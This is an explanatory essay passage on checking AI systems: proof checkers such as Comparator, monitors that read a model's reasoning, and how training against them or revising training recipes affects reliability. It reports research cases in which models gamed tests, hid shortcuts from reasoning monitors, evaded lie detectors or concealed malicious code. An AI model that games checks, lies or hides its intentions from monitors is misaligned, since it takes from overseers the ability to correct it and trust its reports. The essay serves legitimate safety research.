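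A newer tool called Comparator enforces several of these rules. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used it to judge AI systems' attempts at 68 open conjectures. Comparator takes a trusted copy of the theorem and an untrusted submission, and compiles each in isolation so that code in the submission cannot tamper with the verdict. The submission has to prove the same statement, with the same definitions, and may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator itself and the software that isolates the submission.

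The two groups differ on how much Comparator covers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the "apply?" fault as an example of a problem it does not address. Based on Adamczewski and Bloom's description, Comparator should catch the proofs that Vamshi and Yang removed, since those depended on an axiom outside the permitted three. But it cannot check whether the trusted statement is the right one. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, personally reviewed the automatically translated statements.

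### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers who test language models for misalignment have no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel. One of their best sources of evidence is the model's written reasoning, because a model that is about to cheat often states its plan there. A second model, called a monitor, can read the reasoning and flag such plans.

In 2025, OpenAI tried using a monitor's verdicts in training. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model as it learned to program. In one case, the model noticed that the tests checked only whether a function finished, so it wrote a function that only returned "true". When the researchers penalised this kind of reasoning, the model stopped revealing its intentions but kept taking the shortcuts.

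Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model discussed would have reported a large improvement and missed the unmentioned ones.

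MacDermott's argument predicts this change. The reasoning was useful evidence because the model had no incentive to keep shortcuts out of it. The penalty created that incentive, so a monitor that depends on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed more of them afterwards. If Google had used the monitor only to discard models, the monitor's miss rate would have stayed at the level ordinary training produced.

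Google now avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use them to find and repair weaknesses in its training environments (the tasks and scoring programs the model learns from). thezvi thinks Google's current methods have not put enough pressure on the reasoning to make it much less useful. But indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring is getting harder. Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on difficult tasks.

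Other experiments had better results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one by the research organisation FAR that used a lie detector based on a model's internal activations. The training data paired truthful answers with deceptive ones, and raters preferred the deceptive answer unless the detector flagged it. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 per cent, they lied less than 25 per cent of the time. A weaker detector could also be enough if training kept the model close to its original, honest version.

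MacDermott's assumption therefore held for the weak detector and failed for the strong one. A detector that misses 20 per cent of lies would be a poor screen by the standards of formal verification, yet training against it made the models mostly honest, probably because evading it was harder than telling the truth. A developer cannot count on this without testing it, because the threshold of 70 to 80 per cent comes from one experimental set-up. A model that still lies in up to a quarter of its answers is also hardly safe.

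Using several monitors may also make evasion harder. Anthropic trained a model to hide malicious code from a monitor that read only the finished program, and separately from one that also read the model's reasoning. In each case, the model used its reasoning to get past the monitor. When it had to get past both at once, its reasoning no longer helped. Josh Levy, commenting on the OpenAI study, points out that OpenAI's monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. He suggests that solving the task honestly might have been easier than evading a monitor that saw both.

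According to the same essay, Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a general rule that rewards for a model's reasoning make the reasoning less informative when those rewards conflict with the rewards for the final answer. If shortcuts still increased the model's score in Google's accidental run, the two rewards conflicted because the model gained by taking a shortcut and lost by writing about it.

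### Retraining on a sound verifier's counterexamples

A developer can train a model against a sound formal verifier without weakening the proof, as long as the final proof is done after the last change to the model. Soundness guarantees that the proof holds even for a model trained on the verifier's counterexamples.

Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, put verification into the training loop. When the verifier finds an input on which the policy acts unsafely, their method uses it as a correction to show the policy the right move. They tested the method on Frozen Lake, where a character crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The policies became safer and succeeded more often, and training took up to 70 per cent fewer episodes. By contrast, a developer who screens policies uses a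 counterexample only as a reason to discard the policy.

But the proof covers only the inputs in X, and the corrections can change what the policy does elsewhere. Consider a robot that moves forward whenever the free space ahead is more than 0.15 m. The property is that it does not move forward if the space ahead is 0.2 m or less and there is at least 0.5 m of space to its left. The verifier finds a counterexample, with 0.18 m ahead and 0.6 m to the left, and the developer retrains the policy. Suppose it now moves forward whenever the space ahead exceeds

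0.15 + 0.5 × (space to the left − 0.3) metres.

With 0.5 m of space to the left, the threshold is 0.25 m, and it rises as that space increases. The property therefore holds for every input in X, and a sound verifier can prove it. In a corner with only 0.1 m to the left, the threshold is 0.05 m, so the robot stops 0.05 m from the wall, compared with 0.15 m before the correction. The property does not cover this case because X requires more space on the left.

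Training could also have produced this policy by chance, and screening would have passed it, but the two methods differ in how often this happens. Screening selects from behaviours that ordinary training produces, whereas training on a counterexample pushes the policy to change inside X, whatever the effect outside it. The side effects may be good or bad. Learning to stop for one obstacle may well teach a policy to stop for others, and the higher success rates that Raviv and colleagues report suggest that their corrections did no general harm. A developer can check for side effects by repeating the ordinary tests after retraining, or by adding the corner to X and running the verifier again.

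This only works if the verifier is sound. The gradient search from the Turtlebot study missed a third of the collision violations. If a developer retrained the policies on the violations the search found, and stopped when it found no more, every policy that still violated the property would pass. The retraining might make the robots safer, since the counterexamples would all be real, but the final pass would no longer provide any evidence because the developer had kept training until the search found nothing.

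### Screening, changing the recipe and screening again

Many developers do something between discarding failures and training on them. They screen some models, look at what went wrong, change the training data, rewards or settings, and train new models. The verdicts never enter the training loss, but they influence which models the developer trains next. Google's use of monitors to repair its training environments is a careful version of this process.

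MacDermott's numbers show how much the result can vary. If 100 projects each train one model, 18 models pass at the first attempt, and 9 of those are aligned. The other 82 projects, which have 81 misaligned models and one aligned model, adjust their training recipes until a model passes.

If the adjustments are unrelated to why the models failed, each new model is a fresh draw from the original pool. Half of the 82 replacements are then aligned, and 50 of the 100 projects end up with an aligned model. If each adjustment only hides the problem, one replacement is aligned and the total is 10. If half the projects make the first kind of adjustment and half make the second, the total is 30.

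The loop can also do better than pure screening. A developer who reads the failures may find and fix their cause, such as a scoring program that gives full marks for cheating. If 70 per cent of the adjustments fix a model's misalignment and the rest only hide it, 67 of the 100 projects end up with an aligned model. With the other numbers unchanged, the loop does better than pure screening as long as at least about half of the adjustments fix the misalignment.

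The developer cannot tell from the pass rate which kind of adjustment they have made. Suppose a developer starts with recipe A and tries two revisions. Recipe B adds training examples that resemble the test, so misaligned models pass more often, while recipe C removes a cause of misalignment.

| Recipe | Aligned models | Misaligned models that pass | Pass rate | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
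| A | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 63% | 14% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In all three, 90 per cent of aligned models pass. The developer sees only the pass rates and will probably choose B, which makes a passing model less likely to be aligned than under the original recipe. Although no model has trained on the test's verdicts, the developer has used them to choose a recipe, and the result is nearly as bad as in MacDermott's case of training on the test.

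Fresh data does not remove this error, unlike the overfitting that comes from reusing test data. Because the test has a blind spot, a thousand new questions of the same type would give recipe B the same 63 per cent.

A different kind of test that the developer has kept out of the loop can expose it. Suppose this second test also passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Among models that passed the first test, 82 per cent of those from recipe C pass the second, but only 21 per cent of those from recipe B, so the developer can see that C is better. A model that passes both tests has a 99 per cent chance of being aligned if it came from C, and a 60 per cent chance if it came from B.

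The second test has to detect something that the recipe did not also teach the model to hide. In a reply to Nanda quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen gives this as the main reason for caution about training on a model's internal state. Developers who train only on behaviour can still check the reasoning and the internals, but if they train on the internals too, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda replies that internals offer many different signals, and that one may still work when another fails. For example, a developer could train against a fixed probe, then fit a new one for evaluation. Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps and training against each new version, which could produce a model that no probe can read.

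A second test also loses its value if the developer keeps revising the training recipe after failures, because after several rounds the recipe may produce misaligned models that pass both tests. If a failure points to a specific fault, such as a flawed reward, the developer can fix it and restart from a point before the fault had any effect. If the failure shows only that something is wrong, further adjustments are more likely to hide the problem than to fix it, and the developer will need a third test that was not used in the earlier rounds.

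With a sound verifier, the same loop is much safer. A policy that violates the property can't pass, whatever recipe produced it, so the column for bad models that pass would be zero for A, B and C. A higher pass rate would then mean that more of the policies have the property, or that the verifier finishes on more of them. The recipe can still change any behavior the property doesn't cover, as it did with the robot in the corner, so a developer who has changed the recipe ten times to get more proofs should repeat the tests of ordinary performance on the policy that passes.
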